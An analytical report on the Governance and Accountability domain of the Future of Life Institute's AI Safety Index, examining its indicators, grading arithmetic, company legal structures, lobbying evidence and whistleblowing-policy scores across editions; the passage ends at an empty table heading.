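# The Governance and Accountability domain of the FLI AI Safety Index

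## What the domain covers and how a grade is produced

The AI Safety Index grades the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published four editions: December 2024, Summer 2025 (July), Winter 2025 (December) and Summer 2026 (July). FLI's staff collect evidence about each company, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades from A to F. Each company gets a grade in each of six domains and an overall grade that averages the six. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

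The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a stake in the debate it is grading. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), and one item in the Index records whether a company endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence.

The Governance and Accountability domain assesses the company rather than its models, covering how the company is structured and whether its staff can safely raise concerns. The index's other five domains are Risk Assessment (testing for dangerous capabilities), Current Harms (safety benchmarks and real incidents), Safety Frameworks (a company's published rules for handling severe risks), Existential Safety (plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people) and Information Sharing (openness, including on public policy).

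The Governance and Accountability domain assesses whether a company's structure and daily operations "prioritize meaningful accountability for the real-world impacts of its AI systems". This definition comes from the grading sheet in the appendix of the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 report, *AI Safety Index* (2026). The report's method chapter mistakenly repeats the description of Information Sharing under the governance heading. The Winter 2025 report contains the same error.

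### The indicators

The domain now has four indicators, which are topics on which FLI collects evidence about every company. Company Structure & Mandate covers a company's legal form and ownership, and whether they would let management put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. The other three cover whistleblowing: how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is when FLI assesses it against 29 items, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Reviewers give a single letter grade to the whole domain rather than grading each indicator.

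This domain had ten indicators in the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). It had five in the Summer 2025 edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its present four by the Winter 2025 edition (2025). The only indicators that FLI added for Summer 2026 went into Current Harms.

| Topic | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
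| Company structure | Yes | Yes, with mandate | Yes, with mandate | Yes, with mandate |
| Whistleblowing | One indicator, together with non-disparagement agreements | Three: policy transparency, policy quality, reporting culture and track record | Same three | Same three |
| Lobbying | In Transparency & Communication | Yes | In Information Sharing | In Information Sharing |
| Board of directors | Yes | No | No | No |
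| Leadership | Yes | No | No | No |
| Partnerships | Yes | No | No | No |
| Internal review | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mission statement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compliance with public commitments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Military uses | Yes | No | No | In Current Harms |
| Terms of service | Yes | No | No | No |
| Indicators in the domain | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In 2024, one of the domain's ten indicators covered whistleblowing, together with non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts that forbid staff to criticise the company. In 2026, three in four indicators cover whistleblowing. Reviewers don't have to weigh the indicators equally, but most of what they now read in the governance sheet is about whistleblowing, so a 2024 grade and a 2026 grade rest on rather different evidence.

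Other indicators still cover some of the missing topics. The structure indicator includes governing bodies with real power over management, and Safety Frameworks has an indicator on risk governance that includes independent oversight. Partnerships and terms of service have no indicator of their own in the Summer 2026 list. The change to lobbying is the most likely to confuse readers. For Winter 2025, FLI renamed the lobbying indicator "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" and moved it to Information Sharing, but didn't mention the move in its account of what had changed. A company's lobbying therefore counts towards its governance grade in July 2025 but not in December 2025.

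### Companies, evidence and the survey

FLI starts by choosing the companies. It looks for those with the most capable models in public use, and for the last two editions it has worked from Arena, a public leaderboard of language models. For Summer 2026 it took the rankings of 11 April 2026, considered who was still investing in frontier systems, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The group has grown by one each time:

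- December 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai
- Summer 2025: DeepSeek joins
- Winter 2025: Alibaba Cloud joins
- Summer 2026: the French company Mistral joins

Slipping down the leaderboard does not mean immediate removal. FLI kept Meta for an extra edition in Winter 2025 and DeepSeek in Summer 2026.

Evidence gathering then runs up to a cut-off, which for Summer 2026 was 3 June. Later company actions are left for the next edition. FLI works mostly from public material: policy documents, technical reports, testimony, court cases and the press. It prefers a company's own documents, but relies heavily on journalists for the treatment of whistleblowers because companies seldom publish information about it. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some evidence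 carries over from one edition to the next. For example, the Summer 2026 entry on Anthropic's structure is labelled "Same as AI Safety Index Summer 2025".

FLI sends each company a questionnaire to fill the gaps. The first one had 85 questions in seven categories, and only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed FLI to things they had already published, and OpenAI decided not to support the project. Companies that did not engage lost one grade step in the Transparency & Communication domain, so governance grades were unaffected.

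For Summer 2025 FLI cut the survey to 34 questions and aimed it at the areas where companies disclose least, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of models. Three of seven companies answered: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. The same survey did better in Winter 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them and made it five of eight. In Summer 2026 it was five of nine, with Meta in and xAI out. (The latest survey has 35 questions according to the method chapter and 34 according to its own introduction. The section headings add up to 34.)

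Sixteen of those questions are about whistleblowing, so the survey matters more to this domain than to any other. However, the response rate somewhat overstates how much new information the survey collected on the subject. In Summer 2026, Google DeepMind and Z.ai both chose the option "No changes since last year", which skips the whistleblowing section. Google DeepMind had answered that section in the previous round, but Z.ai had skipped it then too. Only three of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, gave new answers about whistleblowing, which makes up most of the domain.

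FLI publishes the survey answers in full and copies the relevant ones into the grading sheet, the file the reviewers work from. For each indicator, the sheet has a definition, a rationale and a table of evidence by company, with links to the sources. The Summer 2026 governance sheet also includes a note that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, and summaries of provisions in California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315, state laws that protect certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. FLI tells the reviewers to treat such material as context and not as a threshold for any grade. The sheet ends with a grid where a reviewer enters a letter grade for each company and, optionally, a comment.

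### The panel and its scale

FLI picks the reviewers based on expertise and an absence of conflicts of interest. There were seven in December 2024, six in Summer 2025, eight in Winter 2025 and seven in Summer 2026. Four people have served on every panel: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, AI researchers in Montreal; and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh served only on the first panel. Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance joined in Winter 2025. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, joined in Summer 2026. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman, a governance specialist at Berkeley who had served since the first panel, left before that edition.

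Not all reviewers grade governance, because FLI assigns domains by expertise. In 2024 at least four reviewers graded every domain, and in Winter 2025 FLI required at least three per domain. The Summer 2026 report gives neither a minimum nor the number of reviewers who graded this domain.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sets no formula for weighting the indicators, so each reviewer decides how much each one counts. For example, one reviewer may treat legal structure as decisive, while another may give that weight to the record on whistleblowers. In 2024, FLI also invited reviewers to use what they knew from outside the sheet. Reviewers all use the same short grading scale. The scale below takes its wording from the Summer 2026 sheet and its numbers from that edition's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

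| Grade | Value | Wording for Governance and Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | "Clear, enforceable accountability across all levels; strong whistleblowing, legal, and oversight systems." |
| B | 3.0 | "Defined governance roles and accountability measures; minor gaps in enforcement or transparency." |
| C | 2.0 | "Basic accountability mechanisms; limited clarity or inconsistent application." |
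| D | 1.0 | "Weak governance; vague roles and limited channels for reporting or oversight." |
| F | 0 | "No credible accountability framework; governance absent or nominal." |

Reviewers grade on an absolute scale, measuring each company against these descriptions rather than against its rivals, so in principle all nine could get an A or all could get an F.

Winter 2025 used the same wording, but the December 2024 scale was more demanding near the top. A B then required practices and structures that "fully ensure the company prioritizes public safety", while a B now allows minor gaps. The focus has also shifted from whether public safety comes first to whether a company has defined roles, reporting channels and enforcement, all of which it could plausibly have without putting safety first. This is another reason to be careful when comparing 2024 grades with later ones.

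### From letters to a score

Reviewers can add a plus or minus to a letter grade, which changes its value by about a third of a point. An A+ is 4.3, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on. The domain score is the unweighted mean of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores. Because the domains count equally regardless of how many indicators they have, governance makes up a sixth of the overall score (about 17%) but has 4 of the 37 indicators in Summer 2026 (about 11%).

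FLI converts a company's average score back to a letter by treating the letter values as boundaries. The published results fit the rule that a company gets the highest letter whose value its average reaches, with no rounding up. Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 in Winter 2025 was therefore a D-, 0.02 short of a D. OpenAI's 2.28 in Summer 2026 is a C on the scorecard for the same reason, although the results chapter lists it once as a C+.

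Suppose a company has a strong charter but a poor record with staff who complain, and four reviewers grade its governance. One thinks the charter matters most and gives a B (3.0). Two others give a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0). The fourth cares mainly about how the company treated its staff and gives a D+ (1.3). The mean is 2.15, so the company gets a C for governance. If its other five domain scores are 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 0.8 and 2.8, the mean of all six is 2.06, and its overall grade is also a C.

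If the fourth reviewer instead decided that the charter matters most and gave a B+ (3.3), the governance score would rise to 2.65, a C+, on the same evidence. The overall score would rise only to 2.14 and would still be a C.

An outsider can redo only part of this calculation for a real company. The December 2024 report gives domain scores to two decimal places, so the last step is easy to check. Anthropic's six scores were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, and their mean is the published 2.13. The Summer 2026 report gives domain results only as letters, and a B could be any average from 3.0 to just under 3.3. Outsiders can't check the earlier step, from reviewers' grades to domain score, in any edition. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential and quotes the reviewers' comments without names, so a reader who sees a C for governance cannot tell whether the panel agreed on it or split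 between a B and a D.

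## Judging company structure, board oversight and lobbying

The evidence behind a governance grade is easier to check than the grade itself. For the company structure indicator, FLI checks whether anything legally binding lets a company put safety before profit. It looks for arrangements that restrain managers or shareholders, such as a cap on investors' returns, a governing body with real power, or status as a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

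The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives detail on company structure only for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral consist of the words "For-profit company", and the one for Google DeepMind adds only that it is part of Google. A grader learns from these entries that the companies have no special legal form, but not who controls the votes or who could overrule the chief executive.

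### Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with an unusual feature, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and can choose and remove some of its directors. The number of directors the Trust can choose grows in stages, as time passes and as the company raises money, and is meant to reach a majority of the board within four years. Existing trustees pick new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The company must notify the Trust before doing anything that could significantly alter the corporation or its business.

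Notice is weaker than a veto, though, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the whole arrangement. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, so the Trust should be hardest to undo when it has the most power. FLI doesn't give the percentages or the number of directors the Trust has chosen so far. A grader would probably want those two facts most, because a Trust that has filled half the board is a much stronger safeguard than one that merely could. The entry also omits how votes are divided among stockholders, so a grader can't tell who could form a supermajority.

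From December 2024 until the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), FLI's entry on company structure described the structure to reviewers as fine-tuned to handle extreme events "with humanity's interests in mind". Reviewers are supposed to make that judgment themselves. FLI removed the phrase for Summer 2026 but labels the entry as unchanged.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and received any earnings above a cap set for investors and employees. FLI noted that the size of the cap was not public. OpenAI also promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.

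In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and release it from the nonprofit's control. In return, the nonprofit would receive equity and use it to fund separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders argued that they needed the change to attract investment. In an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, arguing that the plan was illegal and would remove safeguards that the nonprofit and the attorneys general provided. In May 2025 OpenAI's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

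OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee still oversees safety across the whole organisation. The Foundation also holds equity that FLI put at about $130 billion, and gets more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. It therefore has more money to give away when OpenAI does well commercially, an important difference from Anthropic's Trust, whose trustees have no stake in Anthropic.

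One reviewer in Winter 2025 called the outcome "not optimal" but "far better than expected", which seems fair given what OpenAI had first proposed. The panel was concerned that OpenAI's executives have the final say on individual releases, while an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the committee provides oversight. In Summer 2026, FLI recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the advisory group.

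Graders also have to watch for outdated text, because FLI reprints the old entry beneath the new one. The old entry describes the profit cap in the present tense, and FLI doesn't say whether the cap survived the restructuring.

### xAI

xAI is the best test of how far the structure evidence can be trusted. The company registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, the next month. In May 2024 it amended its charter again and gave up that status. It didn't announce this. In November 2024 xAI sued OpenAI and described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it was still doing so in May 2025. The change became public in August 2025.

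Two editions of the Index wrongly listed xAI as a benefit corporation after that status had ended. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded the status and, on that basis, credited xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, with a mandate to prioritise safety. FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) repeated the claim fourteen months after the status had ended. It added that Nevada's attorney general could sue a benefit corporation that drifted from its mission, a safeguard that couldn't have applied to xAI by then. It also gave the company a registered purpose, "to advance human scientific discovery", which came from an article written by Grok, xAI's chatbot. In the Winter 2025 edition, FLI corrected the purpose in a footnote and described the change of status in the main entry, but didn't acknowledge that the two earlier editions had got the status wrong.

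FLI treated a 2023 filing as if it were current. Its links for the claim went mainly to press coverage and to Nevada's general definition of a benefit corporation. FLI acknowledges that it has to take official company reports on trust, but that wasn't quite the problem here. Relying on xAI's own statements would not have helped, since the company was telling a court the same thing. Someone needed to look up the current charter, and anyone checking a structure grade should do that first.

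The Summer 2026 entry may already have a similar gap. FLI records that SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion, but does not say what legal form SpaceX has or who controls it.

### What happened to board oversight

In December 2024 the board of directors had an indicator of its own. FLI looked at whether directors were independent, whether they had unusual powers over safety, and whether they had a mandate to put safety before profit. It recorded the following:

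| Company | Board and voting control | Powers or duties related to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One of four directors independent | Approves changes to the company's safety framework; receives deployment decisions and the evidence for them before they take effect |
| OpenAI | Majority independent | Can reverse the chief executive's high-stakes deployment decisions; decides when OpenAI has reached AGI |
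| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board, majority independent; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 51.3% of votes | None recorded |
| Meta | Majority independent; chief executive Mark Zuckerberg holds 61.1% of votes | None recorded |
| xAI | Musk is the sole director | None recorded |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No independent directors | Takes part in crisis response training |

Some of this information was weakly sourced even then. For the founders' share of Alphabet votes, FLI linked to a news story from 2017. But the information distinguished companies that now look identical in the structure entries. Shareholders can neither stop a founder with most of the votes from accepting lower profits for the sake of safety nor force the founder to do so. Founder control seems at least as relevant to the indicator's question as the label "for-profit company", and the current governance sheet omits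 it for both Meta and Google.

Since 2024, the index has covered board oversight only in scattered places. The structure entries mention Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's committee, and the whistleblowing evidence covers whether staff can report to the board. Other evidence appears in a different domain, Safety Frameworks. The Winter 2025 reviewers noted there that Google DeepMind has several internal bodies that review dangerous capabilities, but they couldn't tell whether any of them could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. FLI was still raising the same problem in Summer 2026. Although this problem concerns accountability, readers who look only at the governance sheet will miss it.

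### Does legal form predict conduct?

FLI justifies the indicator by arguing that, in a race to deploy, an ordinary company's legal duties "may legally compel management to prioritize shareholder returns" even when the risks to society are large. A public benefit corporation or a capped-profit company has other legal duties that can override short-term financial pressure.

The best argument against this is that it exaggerates the difference between ordinary companies and public benefit corporations. American courts give the directors of ordinary companies wide discretion over business decisions, so a board could already delay a model for safety reasons with little legal risk. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, but it doesn't put safety first, and only stockholders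 with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce the balance.

The Index's own evidence gives this argument considerable support. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had about as much formal power as any board in the industry, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and board members left. More recently, FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. Only two of the four are public benefit corporations. Musk's public support for a California AI safety bill, which reviewers praised, came in August 2024, three months after xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status.

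These are only a few cases, and there is one strong counterexample. OpenAI's critics could take their objections to two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, because a charity controlled the company. The nonprofit kept control after that pressure. Critics of Meta could not have made the same appeal, because no charity controls it.

Legal form therefore seems to matter mainly when it gives someone outside management a power they are willing to use. A sensible grader would give modest credit for public benefit corporation status alone, and more for a body that can replace directors or block a release, especially if it has ever done so. FLI has good evidence about which companies have that status, but its evidence about such bodies is patchy.

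### Lobbying

A company's lobbying counted towards its governance grade only in the Summer 2025 edition. FLI put the evidence under Transparency & Communication before that, and has put it under Information Sharing since.

The Summer 2025 evidence was about four pieces of law or policy. The EU AI Act is the European Union's main AI law. SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and which the governor vetoed. The RAISE Act is a similar New York measure. The last was federal preemption, the idea that national rules should override state AI laws. FLI recorded these positions:

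| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing found | Obtained changes that softened it, then gave cautious support | Nothing found | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed | Nothing found | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Lobbied against a "high-risk" label for general-purpose models | Opposed | Trade groups opposed it | Supported |
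| Meta | Lobbied for looser rules and an open-source exemption | Opposed | Affiliated groups opposed it | Supported |
| xAI | Nothing found | Musk supported it | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Zhipu AI | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

The lobbying evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wrote letters against SB 1047, which is direct evidence. On the RAISE Act, FLI relied on letters from groups such as Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. These groups have many members, so their letters are weaker evidence of what Google or Meta asked for. The only evidence for xAI is one post by its chief executive. Anthropic helped to weaken SB 1047 before deciding that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.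 Its conduct can be read favourably or unfavourably, and the reviewers seem to have leaned towards the favourable reading.

The panel treated advocacy as a significant factor. Reviewers noted Anthropic's and Musk's support for SB 1047, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety regulation. Companies that stayed silent were marked down less. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each got a D+ for governance, above Google DeepMind's D and Meta's D-, although FLI had found very little about either Chinese company in this domain. It is unclear whether they lobbied less or just left fewer traces in sources that FLI could find.

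When FLI moved the indicator, it also widened the definition to include helping to draft regulations and standards, which gave reviewers information about Chinese developers. In Winter 2025 FLI credited DeepSeek with helping to write a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba with work on a binding one for labelling AI-generated content. The main American news in that edition was SB 53, the California law that succeeded SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it but said it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones. FLI saw that preference as a departure from the company's earlier defence of state laws. OpenAI took no public position on the bill but urged California to harmonise its rules with federal and global ones. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed the bill.

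By Summer 2026 the criticism focused more on whether companies' words matched their actions. The Future of Life Institute reported that at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice, and recommended that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their public statements on safety. Anthropic received no such recommendation, but was given others on issues including its weakened pause pledge and safeguards on military use.

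None of this counted towards the governance grades in the same edition, which were B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and C- for Google DeepMind. A reader who treats those grades as a verdict on lobbying will miss the criticism of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and may also mistake a rise since Summer 2025 for better behaviour when FLI had only moved the lobbying evidence to another domain. The Information Sharing grade, a B- for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, isn't a good substitute because lobbying is one of ten indicators in that domain, alongside such things as publishing system prompts and answering FLI's survey. Readers can judge a company's lobbying only from the entry headed "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", not from either grade.

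## Scoring whistleblowing policies and their record in practice

People who work at an AI company may learn of dangers long before outsiders can, since a model might behave badly in testing or while it is used only internally. Whistleblowers are also probably the only way the public can find out whether companies keep their voluntary safety promises, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

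AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that in about 75% of successful cases the whistleblower had first reported internally, as had 95% of those who suffered retaliation. Most whistleblowers report internally, so the 95% figure is less alarming than it looks, but it's still a good reason to ask how safe the internal channels are.

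The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies. Under its earlier name, OAISIS, it helped the Future of Life Institute (FLI) research policy quality for the Summer 2025 Index, when FLI replaced its single whistleblowing indicator with three. AIWI also uses Index data in its own assessments, so the two organisations' assessments are not fully independent of each other.

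### Policy transparency

FLI defines three tiers of transparency: nothing public, fragments public and full policy public. The top tier has two further steps. The first requires that outsiders can read all the details, without references to internal documents they can't see. The second requires the company to publish results, such as how many reports it received, how many were anonymous and what it did about them. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish such statistics annually, but none of the nine AI companies does.

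In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute put only OpenAI in the top tier for whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fragments of theirs, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published nothing. The institute gave xAI no tier and noted only that it had answered the survey. Later editions of the index describe the evidence without assigning tiers, so graders have to assign them. Based on the Summer 2026 evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic have public policies, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published nothing, and the other five companies have published fragments.

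OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its own in December 2025, and AIWI noted that no scandal or regulator had forced it to. Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic hasn't published. The Future of Life Institute describes the published policy as a public-facing whistleblowing policy but doesn't state this limit, so graders have to infer it from the policy's title.

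AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign, which began in July 2025 and has more than 35 signatories, asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first and statistics on outcomes later. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company.

### Policy quality

For the second indicator, FLI rates each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups:

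- **Reporting channels, access and coverage (8 items):** for example, whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy protects former employees.
- **Protections against retaliation (7 items):** for example, whether non-disparagement agreements have an exception for safety concerns.
- **Investigations (5 items):** for example, whether the company acknowledges a report within seven days and allows appeals.
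- **Quality assurance (5 items):** for example, whether the company trains staff and has outsiders audit the system.
- **AI-specific provisions (4 items):** for example, whether the policy covers breaches of a safety framework and deception of outside evaluators.

FLI took most of the items from three general standards: ISO 37002 (an international guideline on whistleblowing systems), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU Whistleblowing Directive. It added the AI-specific items itself.

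FLI doesn't explain how it turns 29 ratings into a score, but the printed figures are consistent with averaging the items within each of five groups and then averaging the group results. Anthropic's ratings for reporting channels in Summer 2026 were 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 and 7, which average 8.25. Its other group averages were 7.0 for protections, 3.0 for investigations, 0 for quality assurance and 10 for AI-specific provisions. The average of all five is 5.65, which FLI prints as 5.7.

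Because the groups count equally but have different numbers of items, each item in a smaller group has more effect on the total. Raising an AI-specific item from 0 to 10 adds 0.5 to the total, while the same change to a reporting-channel item adds 0.25. Giving AI-specific items more weight is arguably reasonable in an index about AI safety. But a company can satisfy them by adding a few topics to the list of concerns its policy covers, which is much easier than building a system that investigates complaints well.

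The table shows group averages and totals recalculated from the Future of Life Institute's published item ratings for Summer 2026, alongside the published scores.

| Company | Channels | Protections | Investigations | Quality assurance | AI-specific | Recalculated total | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8.3 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 10 | 5.65 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6.4 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 0 | 10 | 5.85 | 5.6 |
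| OpenAI | 8.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.38 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 6.9 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 4.74 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The main discrepancy is in Google DeepMind's average for the four AI-specific items, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) prints as 9 even though it gives the company a 10 on each. The average was correctly 9 in Winter 2025, when the items scored 10, 10, 8 and 8, so FLI appears to have updated the item scores but not the average. Correcting it moves Google DeepMind into first place, 0.2 ahead of Anthropic.

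xAI's printed score also matches its Winter 2025 ratings rather than its new ones. Mistral's printed score and group averages are identical to Alibaba's, which suggests that someone copied the wrong column.

If all 29 items counted equally, Google DeepMind would score 5.90, Anthropic 5.86 and OpenAI 5.83, so the three companies are effectively tied.

The low ratings for quality assurance are more informative. Of the 45 ratings (nine companies on five items), 44 are 0, and the exception is Meta's 10 for training. No company got any credit for monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation, either. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute also scored the ISO standard itself, leaving out the AI-specific items, and gave it 8.35. Unfortunately, it has since dropped that comparison, which showed how far the companies are from ordinary good practice.

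Even some of these zeros may be too harsh. Anthropic's published policy includes a commitment to ongoing monitoring and to internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first for a frontier AI company. In Summer 2025, before the policy was public, FLI gave Anthropic 7 for measuring effectiveness and 8 for independent certification. Afterwards, it gave Anthropic 0 for both.

### Checking the ratings against a published policy

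OpenAI's policy is the easiest to check. The first version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), covered breaches of laws or company policies on AI safety. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a longer one that also covers good-faith concerns about harm when nobody has broken a rule. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges the new version the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company and finds that OpenAI has at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. FLI's score nevertheless puts OpenAI third.

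Two ratings account for much of this difference. FLI gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, down from 10 in Winter 2025. The 0 is wrong, because under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can report anonymously through a service called the Integrity Line, and the company can reply through it without learning who they are.

OpenAI also got 0 for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, again down from 10. But it promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports to an outside authority in good faith, and directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. A 10 may be too generous, since OpenAI doesn't name a dedicated AI safety institute, but 0 is hard to defend. Restoring both ratings to 10 would lift OpenAI to 6.1 and into first place.

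Other ratings are too high. FLI gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no commitment to one. FLI also gave OpenAI 10 each for acknowledging reports quickly and for giving timely feedback. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30, but only for misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of its AI safety policies. For other AI safety concerns, it sets no deadlines and does not call its review a formal investigation. Cutting the rating for the executive channel to 0 and halving the two for deadlines would bring OpenAI's score back down to about 5.5, close to where it started.

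The errors happen to cancel out in OpenAI's case, but a grader can't count on that. Google DeepMind told FLI that nothing had changed since the previous survey, yet its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. FLI raised its ratings for confidentiality from 2 to 8 and for protecting investigators from 0 to 8, and cut its rating for anonymous reporting from 10 to 0. These changes must come from how FLI rated the evidence or from other material it found. A difference of less than a point between two companies or two editions probably means little.

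### Missing information and private policies

FLI gives 0 whenever it has no information, so a 0 can mean either that a company offers no protection or that it hasn't disclosed the protection it offers. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which score 0 on everything, may have internal policies that their staff can read.

FLI's rule is still better than leaving the items blank, which would let a company improve its average by hiding its weak points. But under this rule, a score of 0 is evidence that the company disclosed nothing on that item, and a grader shouldn't describe it as evidence of a bad policy.

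The more serious problem is that companies get a lot of credit for policies outsiders can't read. In Winter 2025, only OpenAI had published its policy, and it scored 4.8. Google DeepMind got 4.9 and Anthropic 4.7, largely for what they told FLI in the company survey. Only one item in the quality score covers access to the policy. In Summer 2026, Google DeepMind got 2 on that item, compared with 10 for OpenAI and Anthropic, but this lowered its score by only 0.2 points overall.

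FLI's best defence is that publication has its own indicator, so rewarding it heavily here would count it twice. But a survey answer is also weaker evidence of a policy's quality than the published text. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and a company can tick a box without showing the wording that staff would have to rely on. Outsiders can see the mistakes in OpenAI's ratings only because OpenAI published its policy, and they can't check Google DeepMind's ratings in the same way.

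The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hasn't treated survey answers consistently. In the Winter 2025 answers FLI published, Google DeepMind chose the option that promised acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. FLI gave the company 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback, but relied on its survey answers to give it full marks for AI-specific protections.

Meta gained the most from completing the survey. Its score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 in Summer 2026, when it first responded, and its AI-specific ratings went from four zeros to 10, 0, 10 and 10. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Meta described its protocols for reporting AI risks as still under development. FLI may therefore have given full marks for protections that staff couldn't yet use.

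### How the items compare with the law

California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 now require some of what FLI scores. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also gives examples of good whistleblowing practice. The table draws on FLI's summaries, and on AIWI for the quarterly reports.

| Duty or example | Source | Closest FLI item |
|---|---|---|
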